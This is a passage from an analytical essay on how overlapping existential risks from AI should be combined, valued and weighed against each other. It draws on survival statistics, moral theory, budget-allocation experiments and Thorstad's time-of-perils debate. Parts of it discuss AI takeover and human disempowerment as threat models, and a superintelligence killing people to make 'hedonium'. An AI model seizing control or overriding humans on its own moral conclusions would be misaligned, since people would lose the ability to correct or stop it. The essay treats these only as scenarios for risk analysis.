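Tsiatis showed that this is true in general. Let *Y*₁ be the age at which an animal would die if only the first cause existed, and *Y*₂ the same for the second. The data contain only the smaller of the two and which one it was. For any such data, there is a model with independent causes that fits perfectly. A good fit was therefore no evidence that the causes were independent, although researchers at the time often assumed independence, found that their model matched the data, and took this as encouraging.

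The mistake can be large. In his example, the chance that an animal would survive the first cause to age *t*₁ and the second to age *t*₂ is

P(*Y*₁ > *t*₁ and *Y*₂ > *t*₂) = exp(−*λt*₁ − *μt*₂ − *θt*₁*t*₂),

where *λ* and *μ* set the strength of each cause and *θ* sets the dependence between them. Take *λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.2 and *θ* = 0.02. If the first cause were the only one, an animal would have a 37 per cent chance of living past age 10. A researcher who had perfect data on both causes but assumed independence would calculate exp(−*λt* − *θt*²/2), which is 14 per cent.

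Critch and Tsimerman's ordering sorts the events into exclusive categories, so their probabilities add up to a correct total, but it doesn't show whether the causes it separates depend on one another. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a review of statistical methods, notes that a model of which event occurs and when does not by itself determine how that event's timing is related to when the others would have occurred.

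Statisticians can make progress with further information or assumptions. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which data on individual characteristics, such as age or treatment, overcome the problem. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) uses restrictions on how such characteristics affect the unseen times, and derives a test that can show the model is wrong. For civilisations, a comparable restriction might be that a certain law changes the risk of a human takeover but not of an AI takeover. The method would then work, but it would need data from many civilisations, some with the law and some without.

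### Events that can happen only once

Extinction rules out later wireheading or inequality among people, but neither of these rules out later extinction. Medical statisticians call this one-way pattern "semi-competing risks". *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter for Marginal Survival Inference* (2026) gives the example of a patient who can still die after a relapse, whereas death rules out a later relapse.

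Such data reveal more because they sometimes record both events. According to *Stage-wise semiparametric analysis of multivariate event times under informative censoring* (2025), the data determine how the two times are related only where the non-fatal event comes first. Records of many civilisations could thus show how often, and how soon, extinction followed entrenched inequality, but not whether the civilisations that died out while still fairly equal would otherwise have become unequal.

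Humanity has only one history and no records of comparable cases, so no future observation can turn a guess about the dependence between these outcomes into a measured frequency. If an elite took permanent control tomorrow, nobody could check whether an AI takeover would otherwise have happened, and extinction would leave nobody to check.

Evidence about whether the scenarios overlap has to come from their causes, such as a race between developers that makes several outcomes more likely. Researchers can test some links in the argument on a smaller scale. Many countries have become more unequal and some have lost their democracies, so they can study whether one change makes the other more likely. They can also test whether safeguards on different AI models fail together. Extinction has no small-scale version, and the step from losing power to extinction rests almost entirely on reasoning about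 what the machines or their owners would do.

A forecaster can at least show what they assume about dependence by giving the chance of each outcome and the chance of the second if the first occurs. For two outcomes, a wrong guess about dependence can change the total by at most a factor of two. The median estimates of AI researchers in 2023 and summit attendees in 2026 differ by a factor of five, so most of the disagreement about the total must have other causes.

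## How bad the combinations are on different moral views

A forecaster could know the exact chance of every combination without knowing how bad each one would be. Harms can overlap just as probabilities do, so adding them up can also mislead. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, provides a useful scale on which extinction with no valuable successors scores 0 and roughly the best future humanity could achieve scores 1. A future scores 0.5 for someone who would be indifferent between getting it for certain and tossing a coin between those two outcomes.

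Suppose that wireheading alone would leave a tenth of the best future's value, and entrenched inequality alone would leave half. The losses of 90 and 50 per cent cannot simply be added, because they total 140 per cent. If each outcome instead removes the same share of whatever value the other leaves, the two together leave 5 per cent. Inequality then removes 50 percentage points when it occurs alone, but only 5 when people are already wireheaded. A second outcome can also make no difference, or even improve matters, depending on what makes a life go well, whose lives count, and whether the distribution of well-being matters.

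### Extinction, with and without successors

The total view judges a future by the combined well-being of everyone who ever lives. If the population stayed at 8 billion for another million years and each person lived 80 years, 100 trillion people would live in that time. The people alive today are less than 0.01 per cent of that number, so on the total view nearly all the loss from extinction consists of good lives that never begin.

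Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. Death is bad for the people who die, but nobody is worse off for never having been born. On these views, extinction would be terrible if a machine killed 8 billion people, but it might do hardly any harm if it came about because contented people had too few children over five centuries. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, cautions that it is not clear what these views imply about extinction. Greaves adds that people who give strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to think extinction bad, and that some think humanity's early end would be good overall because of what people do to other animals.

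On the total view, successors could make up for much of the loss. Greaves thinks it need not be a catastrophe if another intelligent and sentient species replaces *Homo sapiens*. Unconscious machines would preserve none of the value themselves, though Greaves points out that they might create large numbers of beings with good lives. The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in 2017, arguing that people should engineer their own extinction if that would free resources for artificial beings with much better lives.

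Finneron-Burns disagrees and holds that the survival of intelligent life without humans is no better than extinction. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why human bodies matter, and Finneron-Burns suggests an answer based on the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the universe who thinks and flourishes, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own species. On this view, replacing humans with conscious successors would be as bad as replacing them with unconscious ones.

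Consciousness may not be enough to give successors value either. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, examines sentientism, the view that a being matters morally only if some of its experiences feel good or bad. Philosophers test this view with imaginary "Vulcans", who are conscious but never feel pleasure or displeasure. David Chalmers thinks Vulcans would matter. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, thinks they would not. On that view, a civilisation of Vulcans would be worth no more for its own sake than an economy of unconscious machines. Other philosophers think moral standing has little to do with consciousness. If they are right, even an unconscious economy might contain beings whose interests count.

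### Wireheading and the experience machine

Philosophers have three main theories of well-being, or what makes a life good for the person living it. Hedonism counts only pleasure and pain. Desire-satisfaction theories count whether people get what they want. Objective-list theories also count goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Forethought notes that the three usually have similar practical implications today, because money, health and education make life better on all of them. They diverge on wireheading, which offers pleasure without the other goods.

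The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known argument against hedonism in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. In his 1989 version, people enter for life and forget that they did. Friendly aliens run machines for everybody, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick thought we should refuse to enter because we want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not just have the experience of doing so. He called someone floating in the machine's tank "an indeterminate blob", as quoted in God and the Good Life's *The Experience Machine*.

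If pleasure were all that mattered, refusing to enter Nozick's experience machine would be a mistake. Nozick's supporters argue that the best explanation of why so many people refuse is that contact with reality is valuable in itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, philosophers widely treated this argument as a decisive refutation of hedonism until about 2010, when survey experiments began to cast doubt on it.

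In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave first-year students the 1974 version of the thought experiment, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine seemed to ignore the terms of the offer, for example by worrying that it would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine. In one version, which told them that their real life was in a prison, only 3 of 24 chose to leave. He attributed this to status quo bias, the preference for whatever one already has, but the prison detail exaggerates the effect. De Brigard (2025) adds in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* that aversion to risk may also influence the answers.

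Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine. About 55 per cent of respondents thought he should choose the machine permanently. In an earlier round, 60 per cent said this about such a stranger and 48 per cent about one without that history. Weijers concludes that the fairer scenario gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

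Some philosophers have responded by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one simulated. Most people seem to think the real one is better. But both lives contain the same pleasure, so even someone who is 99 per cent sure of hedonism has a reason to choose the real one, in case hedonism is false. A good test has to make people give up some pleasure to have the real life.

Nozick's machine is also a poor model of human wireheading, because it offers a rich imaginary life. *The Universal pure pleasure machine* (Inglis, 2021) described a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant, heroin-like high and nothing else. Only 5.3 per cent of participants at a Chinese university called this a good future that we should want to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that asking about everyone may prompt moral judgements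 instead of judgements about well-being. That is a problem for a test of hedonism but matters much less here, because whether universal wireheading would be a good future is itself a moral question. Participants may still have pictured the high as boring or disgusting, contrary to the description.

Desire-satisfaction theories can support either verdict. Most people want a real life, so forcing them into a machine would frustrate that desire, but the minority who want to plug in would benefit. An implant could also change what people want. *The Desire Machine* imagines an operation that makes patients want whatever actually happens, so all their desires are satisfied and they sink into lethargy. This is a disaster judged by the desires they had before the operation, but their lives are perfect judged by the desires they have afterwards. If earlier desires always took priority, people should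 never give up an old ambition, such as becoming an astronaut.

The paper's solution is to give a satisfied desire more weight the more its object is worth wanting. This avoids the result, but it requires accepting that a person's desires don't fully determine what is good for them.

If an implant made people want things without liking them, its users would do well according to a simple desire theory, because they would keep getting what they craved, but would gain nothing according to hedonism.

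Universal human wireheading can be close to the best possible future or a catastrophe, depending on the moral view. For a hedonist who cares only about people who will exist whatever we do, lasting bliss for all of them leaves little to improve. On an objective-list theory, wireheading removes nearly everything that is good for people except pleasure.

A hedonist who accepts the total view may want much more pleasure than blissful humans could provide. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so a superintelligent AI that acted on this theory would kill us and reuse the material. Bostrom has suggested a compromise that would reserve our own galaxy for people and leave a hundred billion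 others for hedonium. On the hedonist's view, a single planet of wireheads would be good but would contain only a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure.

### Inequality of what?

Suppose one owner has a well-being of 100 and nine other people have 4 each. On the total view, this society is as good as one in which everyone has 13.6, because both total 136. Egalitarians prefer the second society because they think inequality is bad in itself. Prioritarians also prefer it because they think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, though they don't object to the gap itself.

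One simple prioritarian rule adds up the square roots of people's well-being. The unequal society scores 10 + (9 × 2) = 28, and the equal one scores about 37. A society in which all ten people had 8 each would score slightly over 28, so a prioritarian who used this rule would accept a fall in total well-being from 136 to 80 to help the worst off.

If the nine poorer people die, the prioritarian score simply drops from 28 to 10. An egalitarian, however, has to say that the society has improved in one respect, because the inequality has disappeared, even though nobody has benefited. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. An egalitarian can answer that equality is only one of several things that matter, and that the deaths are far worse than the inequality was.

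Now suppose the owner wireheads the other nine and raises their pleasure to 100. On hedonism, everyone now has equal well-being, though one person still owns everything. An egalitarian who cares about power would think the distribution of power had not improved. On an objective-list theory, the nine may be worse off, because they have lost their friendships and projects.

Conscious machines would complicate the comparison. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider artificial minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". If a machine could get far more well-being than a person from the same electricity, the total view might favour giving most of the electricity to machines. Entrenched inequality between people would then be a small part of the question of how to divide resources among people and machines.

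### The combinations compared

The table combines views about well-being, population and distribution. Its assumptions are that people die out without anyone killing them, that wireheading gives real and lasting pleasure and, in the last two columns, that unconscious machines run the economy.

| Moral view | Extinction, then flourishing conscious successors | Extinction, then unconscious machines | Everyone wireheaded | A small elite in charge, everyone else wireheaded |
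|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism with the total view | Could be near the best | Catastrophe | Very good, but near the best only on a vast scale | Much the same |
| Hedonism with a person-affecting view | Little or no harm | Little or no harm | Near the best for those who exist | Much the same |
| Hedonism with prioritarianism, counting future lives | Could be near the best | Catastrophe | Very good | Very good, since the worst off gain most |
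| Desire satisfaction with the total view | Could be near the best | Catastrophe | Good by new desires, bad by old ones | The same for the majority |
| Objective list with the total view | Could be near the best | Catastrophe | Most value lost | Slightly less value lost |
| Egalitarianism about wealth and power | Depends on how equal the successors are | No inequality, but nobody benefits | No objection if nobody controls the rest | Bad |
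| Strong priority to reducing suffering | Bad if many successors suffer | Neutral or good | Good if pain ends | Good if pain ends |
| Finneron-Burns's view of humanity | Humanity ends | Humanity ends | Humanity ends | Humanity survives only in the elite |

Adding a second outcome sometimes makes the first one less bad. On an objective-list theory, a wireheaded world with a small elite is slightly better than one without, because the elite still have friendships and achievements. For a hedonist, wireheading the losers of an unequal society makes up for much of what they have lost. People who give strong priority to reducing suffering may prefer unconscious successors to conscious ones, which could suffer.

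Human extinction followed by unconscious machines is a catastrophe on several moral views, but it is usually no worse than extinction with no successors. The machines make the future worse only if they prevent something valuable from arising later, for example by using resources that another intelligent species would have needed.

### Are existential catastrophes about equally bad?

According to the wiki entry *Total existential risk*, Toby Ord assumes in *The Precipice* (2020) that existential catastrophes are about equally bad, because the differences between them are small compared with how far they all fall short of what humanity could achieve. Suppose that extinction scores 0, a permanent collapse of civilisation 0.02 and full success 1. The two catastrophes then lose 100 and 98 per cent of the value, so it is reasonable to compare the risks by probability alone.

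If any one of these catastrophes would destroy nearly all the value of the future, a second couldn't destroy much more, so a future with both would be about as bad as a future with either. To assess the overall risk, we would then only need the chance that at least one of them occurs.

The most important exception is a future of vast suffering, which would be worse than extinction. An AI that almost shared human values could cause one. If such a future scored −100, it would fall 101 times as far short of full success as extinction does, so a 0.1 per cent chance of it would matter slightly more than a 10 per cent chance of extinction. A second catastrophe might then be an improvement, since extinction would end the suffering.

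Ord's other exception concerns risks that are more likely in worlds with high potential. Suppose that without advanced AI, humanity has a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and otherwise gets a future worth 1. With AI, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, but success is worth 2. Someone who looked only at the risk would reject AI, even though the expected value is 1.6 with it and 0.95 without it. These numbers are invented, and a low enough value for success with AI would reverse the result.

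The assumption also depends on which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. Greaves suggests defining them as events about as bad as early human extinction, or worse, but this works only for people who think extinction is extremely bad. Someone with a person-affecting view might consider a peaceful extinction almost harmless but permanent tyranny a disaster. Entrenched inequality could fall well short of the threshold if most people lived comfortably but could never gain any power. Comparing it with extinction by probability alone would then exaggerate its importance.

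### Does losing control have to be a catastrophe?

The definition of disempowerment doesn't specify what the machines do with their influence. They might look after people well, or fill the universe with happy minds, in which case the result might be better, on the total view, than many futures with humans in charge.

One reason to hope for this is that sufficiently intelligent systems might all discover the same moral truths and act on them. But a system can understand what people mean by "good" without caring about it, and intelligent people have planned many atrocities. Even an AI that acted on moral truths might not spare us, since if it correctly concluded that only total pleasure matters, it would have a reason to turn us into hedonium. The systems might also be conscious and enjoy their lives, or their developers might have given them at least some human values. These possibilities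 make the loss smaller on average, but nobody knows how likely they are.

It also matters whether people choose to give up control. Conscious AI systems might have a just claim to political rights, and sharing power with them might eventually be the right decision. If people chose to share power, they could first find out what the systems were like and what they wanted. An accidental loss of control would remove that chance, and people could not correct the mistake if the systems turned out to be cruel or to feel nothing. Losing control by accident is therefore very likely to be a catastrophe, though it is not one by definition.

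### Surviving and flourishing

*No Easy Eutopia* is part of the 2025 series *Better Futures*, which separates the value of the future into two parts. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding a future with almost no value. "Flourishing" is how good the future would be, on average, if we survive. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill argues that people who care about the future concentrate on surviving and may be neglecting flourishing.

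The expected value of the future is the chance of surviving, *S*, multiplied by the average value given survival, *F*. Perfect survival would add (1 − *S*) × *F*, and perfect flourishing would add *S* × (1 − *F*). With *S* at 80 per cent and *F* at 10 per cent, these are 0.02 and 0.72, so flourishing has 36 times as much room for improvement. But *F* is a guess, and if it were 50 per cent, the ratio would fall to 4. The ratio also doesn't measure how much anyone could do to improve either survival or flourishing.

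Forethought defends a low *F* by arguing that a single flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future. Wireheading and entrenched inequality could each be such a flaw. Forethought's simplest model treats the value of the future as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034. But multiplying the factors partly assumes the conclusion, because it lets one bad factor cancel all the good ones. Averaging the factors instead would give an expected value of 0.5.

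*F* is lower still if value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well. A perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Forethought admits that this way of valuing the future can seem fanatical. On this view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed solar system of free and happy people. Views that put an upper limit on value can avoid this result, but Forethought thinks most of them are demanding in other ways.

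Whether an outcome reduces survival or flourishing (*F*) depends on the moral view. Extinction without successors always counts as a failure to survive. On an objective-list theory, universal wireheading might also count as a failure to survive, because it leaves almost nothing of value. A hedonist, however, could count it as both surviving and flourishing. Entrenched inequality would usually lower *F* rather than survival.

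A future can score low even if the lives in it are good. In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best is barren or hollow. Our own world, without any of its pain, might score that low. A world of entrenched inequality could therefore score almost the same as extinction even if billions of its people were glad to be alive.

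## What preventing one outcome is worth when the others remain

Preventing one bad outcome does little good if another ruins the future anyway. Suppose that outcomes A and B are equally bad, that each has a 20 per cent chance, and that a trajectory with both is no worse than a trajectory with one. The aim is then to avoid both. Completely preventing A raises the chance of avoiding both by

P(A) × (1 − *q*),

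where *q* is the chance that B occurs in the trajectories that would otherwise have contained A. It depends on how the two outcomes are related.

| How A and B are related | What someone prevents | Chance of at least one, before and after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive, and all goes well without A | A | 40% → 20% | 20 points |
| Exclusive, but without A, B is as likely as in other trajectories | A | 40% → 25% | 15 points |
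| Independent | A | 36% → 20% | 16 points |
| A common cause always brings both | Only A | 20% → 20% | None |
| A always causes B, and nothing else does | A | 20% → 0% | 20 points |
| A always causes B, and nothing else does | Only B | 20% → 20% | None |

Preventing an AI takeover may gain less than the full 20 points even if the outcomes are mutually exclusive. An AI takeover and permanent rule by a human elite exclude each other if whichever comes first blocks the other, so stopping the AI takeover gives the elite a chance to take power. The elite does so in a quarter of the 80 per cent of trajectories without an AI takeover. If the risk is the same in the trajectories that would otherwise have had one, prevention gains 15 points, and if an elite would take power in all of them, it gains none.

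In the independent case, we assume that preventing A leaves B's chance at 20 per cent. B would then still occur in a fifth of the futures in which A would have happened, so preventing A lowers the total chance of catastrophe by 16 percentage points.

In the common-cause case, a race between developers might bring both A and B whenever it goes badly. Preventing only A would save nothing, because B would still happen. Stopping the race would save 20 points.

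The last three rows of the table all start from the same forecast, that A and B each have a 20 per cent chance and always occur together. A forecaster could be right about this and still not know whether preventing A would save 20 points or none, because that depends on what causes what. Records of past cases may not help either. In the earlier example of 100 civilisations, nobody could tell from the records whether preventing the 20 AI takeovers would have spared all 20 civilisations, some of them or none.

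The calculation also assumes that a second catastrophe adds no further harm, whereas the harms of ordinary misfortunes usually add up. Preventing a burglary, for example, saves a household the same amount whether or not a pipe also bursts.

The results change again if one outcome is worse than the other. Suppose extinction destroys all the value of the future and entrenched inequality destroys half. A common cause brings about both in 20 per cent of trajectories, with extinction following so soon that the value of the years in between is negligible. Preventing only extinction saves 10 points of expected value instead of none, because the survivors' future keeps half its value. Preventing only the inequality still saves nothing, since everyone dies anyway. If the two outcomes are independent, each with a probability of 20 per cent, preventing extinction saves 18 points and preventing inequality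 saves 8.

### Dividing a budget between several risks

Governments and charities can rarely prevent an outcome completely. More often, they have a limited budget that could slightly reduce several risks. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out the best way to divide such a budget when the risks are independent and one catastrophe is so bad that further ones matter much less.

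The aim is to survive every risk, and the chance of doing so is a product:

(*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂) × …

For each risk, *s* is the chance of surviving it without extra spending, *v* is the money spent on it, and *a* is its "addressability", or how much each unit of money raises the chance of survival.

The best division depends on the ratio *s*/*a*, which Elga and colleagues call complacency. The first unit of money spent on a risk multiplies the overall chance of survival by 1 + *a*/*s*, so money does most good where the ratio is lowest. Spending raises the ratio, however. Once the lowest ratio has risen to the level of the next lowest, the budget should start to fund both risks and keep their ratios equal, and so on until the money runs out. If the budget is *T* and it funds *k* risks, each one gets

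*v* = *T*/*k* + (average starting ratio of the funded risks − this risk's starting ratio).

To find *k*, rank the risks from the lowest ratio to the highest and include as many as possible while the formula still gives the last one a positive amount. The others get nothing. Here is an invented example with a budget of $100 million, which counts as one unit of money:

| Risk | Chance of surviving it now | Chance if it got the whole budget | Ratio | Best share |
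|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 1.25 | $87.5 million |
| B | 60% | 90% | 2 | $12.5 million |
| C | 90% | 95% | 18 | Nothing |

Without any spending, the chance of surviving all three risks is 27 per cent. Splitting the spending equally among them raises it to 41 per cent, and the best division raises it to about 49 per cent.

The rule can favour what looks like the smaller improvement. Elga and colleagues consider two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving and another that it has a 40 per cent chance of surviving. Raising the 4 per cent to 9 is better than raising the 40 per cent to 80, because it more than doubles one factor in the product instead of exactly doubling the other. The chance of surviving both rises from 1.6 per cent to 3.6 per cent in the first case and to 3.2 per cent in the second.

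### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues then tested whether people's choices follow this rule. In November 2023 they asked Americans to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk, with $100 million to divide among three independent risks. Participants saw the probability of each disaster and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability. Each participant worked on six of 120 problems. The analysis covers the 783 people who passed a check that they were following the task.

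On average, participants divided the money too evenly. One measure of evenness is zero when a single risk gets everything and about 1.10 when all three get equal shares. The best allocations averaged 0.83, while the participants' averaged 1.03. Participants rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce easily, but they didn't give enough weight to how likely humanity was to survive each risk in the first place.

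A simple model of participants' choices, with separate weights for addressability and baseline survival, shows the same imbalance. Their weight on addressability was 2.39, fairly close to the 2.98 that best reproduces the ideal allocations. Their weight on baseline survival was 0.97, well below the ideal 3.63.

A second experiment, in January 2024, tested whether the wording had caused the errors. One group of 797 people saw the chances of avoiding each disaster rather than of suffering it. Another group of 492 also saw the number by which full funding would multiply each chance of survival, which left them much less arithmetic to do. The errors persisted in both groups. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59 per cent of those who saw it failed the check, compared with about a third in the other conditions.

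The two experiments include 2,072 participants, none chosen for experience with such decisions. Elga and colleagues want the results repeated with policymakers. As a remedy, they suggest that decision-makers compare complete spending plans instead of seeing projects one by one, with each plan labelled with its effect on the chance that any catastrophe occurs.

That advice is useful even where the allocation rule fails. The rule assumes that each extra dollar does as much good as the last, but returns usually diminish. It also assumes independence, so it can't account for a measure, such as slowing a race, that would raise several factors in the product at once. A complete plan can include such a measure if whoever estimates the overall risk allows for the links between outcomes. If the outcomes aren't equally bad, the label would have to show the expected loss of value instead of the chance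 of any catastrophe.

### When adding the risks is good enough

In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter named Vasco objected that the rule matters only when the risks are very large. In one of the sample problems, the disasters had chances of 98, 91 and 57 per cent, which left less than a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving all three. If each risk is 10 per cent or lower, Vasco argued, adding the reductions is accurate enough. For example, cutting two independent risks from 10 to 9 per cent each raises the chance of surviving both by 1.81 percentage points, while adding the reductions gives 2.

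Elga largely agreed, and compared two risks in reply. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one and a 99 per cent chance of surviving the other, raising the lower chance slightly is worth 10 per cent more than raising the higher one by the same amount. If the lower chance is 80 per cent, the difference is about 24 per cent.

How much this matters for AI therefore depends on whose estimates one accepts. Someone who gives humanity a 95 per cent chance of surviving AI and a 99 per cent chance of surviving some other threat can ignore the correction, which is about 4 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50 per cent, and the chance of surviving the other threat at 90 per cent, should value a small improvement against AI 80 per cent more highly than an equal improvement against the other threat. But differences in what a dollar can achieve against each threat will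 usually be larger than this correction.

People also misjudge smaller risks when they face them repeatedly. In the experiment in *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5, 5 or 10 per cent chance of "extinction", which wiped out their accumulated bonus and ended their earnings. They could pay a small fixed sum to halve the risk in that round, and pay again to halve it further. They spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

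### Why later danger makes safety now worth less

If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving B, raising its chance of surviving A by 5 points adds 4.5 points to its overall chance of survival. If its chance of surviving B is only 40 per cent, the same improvement adds just 2 points. A serious danger from B is a reason to work on B rather than A, and it also weakens the case for spending money on A rather than on something else, such as fighting poverty.

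The philosopher David Thorstad extends this argument to dangers in later centuries. *High risk, low reward* challenges people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In its simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value *v*, every century has the same risk of extinction *r*, and extinction is the only kind of catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then

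*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The future is worth four centuries like ours if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose every century has value *v* if humanity survives it, and each carries the same risk *r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f*, with later risks unchanged, raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and everything expected afterwards. The expected gain is therefore *f* × *v*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving this century's risk is worth half the value of a century, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent.

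Reducing risk looks even less valuable in a high-risk world if we compare equal numbers of percentage points. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 19 per cent is worth a twentieth of a century, while cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent is worth half a century. People who survive this century in the riskier world will probably die out soon afterwards, so saving them preserves less of the future.

More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk, but the reduction is still worth far less when the risk is high. If each century's value grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20 per cent, and 495 times when it is 2 per cent.

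The best way to keep both beliefs is to assume that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level. The next table assumes a risk of 20 per cent per century until the danger passes, and shows the value, in centuries like ours, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
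|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life probably follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the danger lasts a year, the person is almost certain to die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

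He doubts the usual reasons for expecting a short time of perils. Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how this would make the risk many times smaller. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but each country would rather leave the cost to others. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but probably not for a long time against a hostile superintelligence, which could follow them.

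Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applied a similar argument to a published estimate of the value of preventing biological catastrophes. The estimate was based on spending $250 billion to reduce this risk by 1 per cent. In one version, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved, but this left out every other threat and required the reduction to last forever. If the reduction lasts only a century, the cost rises to between $1,800 and $5,000 when the total risk to humanity is 1 per cent per century, and to between $35,000 and $100,000 when it is 20 per cent. Thorstad puts the cost of saving a year of life through the best global health charities at about $100.

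### What Thorstad's critics say

The most important reply for AI is that the danger it poses may not recur every century. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes "state risks", such as asteroids, which last as long as we are exposed to them, from "transition risks", which arise during a change from one situation to another. The arrival of superintelligence may be a transition. It could kill everyone, but if people survived it, the danger might be largely over, and a friendly superintelligence might protect them against other threats. *High risk, low reward* leaves this possibility aside as too large for a single paper.

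Uncertainty about the risk also supports Thorstad's critics. Suppose the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01 per cent. The average of those rates would give humanity about a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. The correct figure is about 18 per cent, because there is an even chance that the risk is the lower one, which gives a 37 per cent chance of surviving that long. Most of the chance of a long future comes from the lower possible risks, which a model with a single fixed risk leaves out.

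*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* supposes a 10 per cent chance that humanity could ever make itself almost perfectly safe, and a 10 per cent chance that no other catastrophe would come first. Together, these doubts make preventing a catastrophe now a hundred times less valuable. The essay argues that this hardly matters because the future could contain so many people, and mentions one estimate of 10⁵² lives. With a number that large, a factor of a trillion wouldn't matter either, so the conclusion depends far more on the estimate than on any evidence about risk. A commenter adds that this defence requires a technology that can eliminate nearly all other risks, which many people who worry about extinction don't expect.

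In a discussion called *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, some readers found it implausible that risk would stay constant, since a rich civilisation that wanted to survive would keep making itself safer. Thorstad replied that a temporary fall isn't enough, because humanity would have a real chance of never dying out only if the risk kept falling fast enough. He asked for explicit models of how that would happen. Another participant thought it a mistake to argue about later risk without looking closely at technology, since technology drives it.

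Thorstad is right that a persistently high risk makes preventing any single catastrophe less valuable. Whether AI leaves such a risk behind is uncertain, so his models alone can't show that preventing an AI catastrophe has only modest value. His critics' argument requires both a reasonable chance of lasting safety and a safe future that is good. A permanent elite with complete control of AI might keep extinction risk close to zero for a million years, but this would end the time of perils through entrenched inequality, another of the four outcomes. If each century of the elite's rule were worth half as much as a free one, preventing extinction beforehand would also be worth only about half as much.

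*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that if we have no idea whether the long-term future will be good or bad overall, preventing extinction is less cost-effective than funding some global health charities.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think attention to extinction does harm by distracting people from the damage AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and invasions of privacy. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The article *Big bang, low bar* quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a milder complaint. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks governance suffers when superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing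 systems urgently need regulation.

The risk of extinction and the current harms of AI can both be real, so this dispute is about competition for attention and money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the critics' case as a formal argument. The critics claim that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future instead of the present. They argue that these effects distract from current harms.

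Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the argument. Investment rose along with talk of extinction, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Total attention can also grow, so more for one subject need not mean less for another. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning biased or toxic material out of training data may help with current harms but do little against extinction. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so critics may want more independent evidence.

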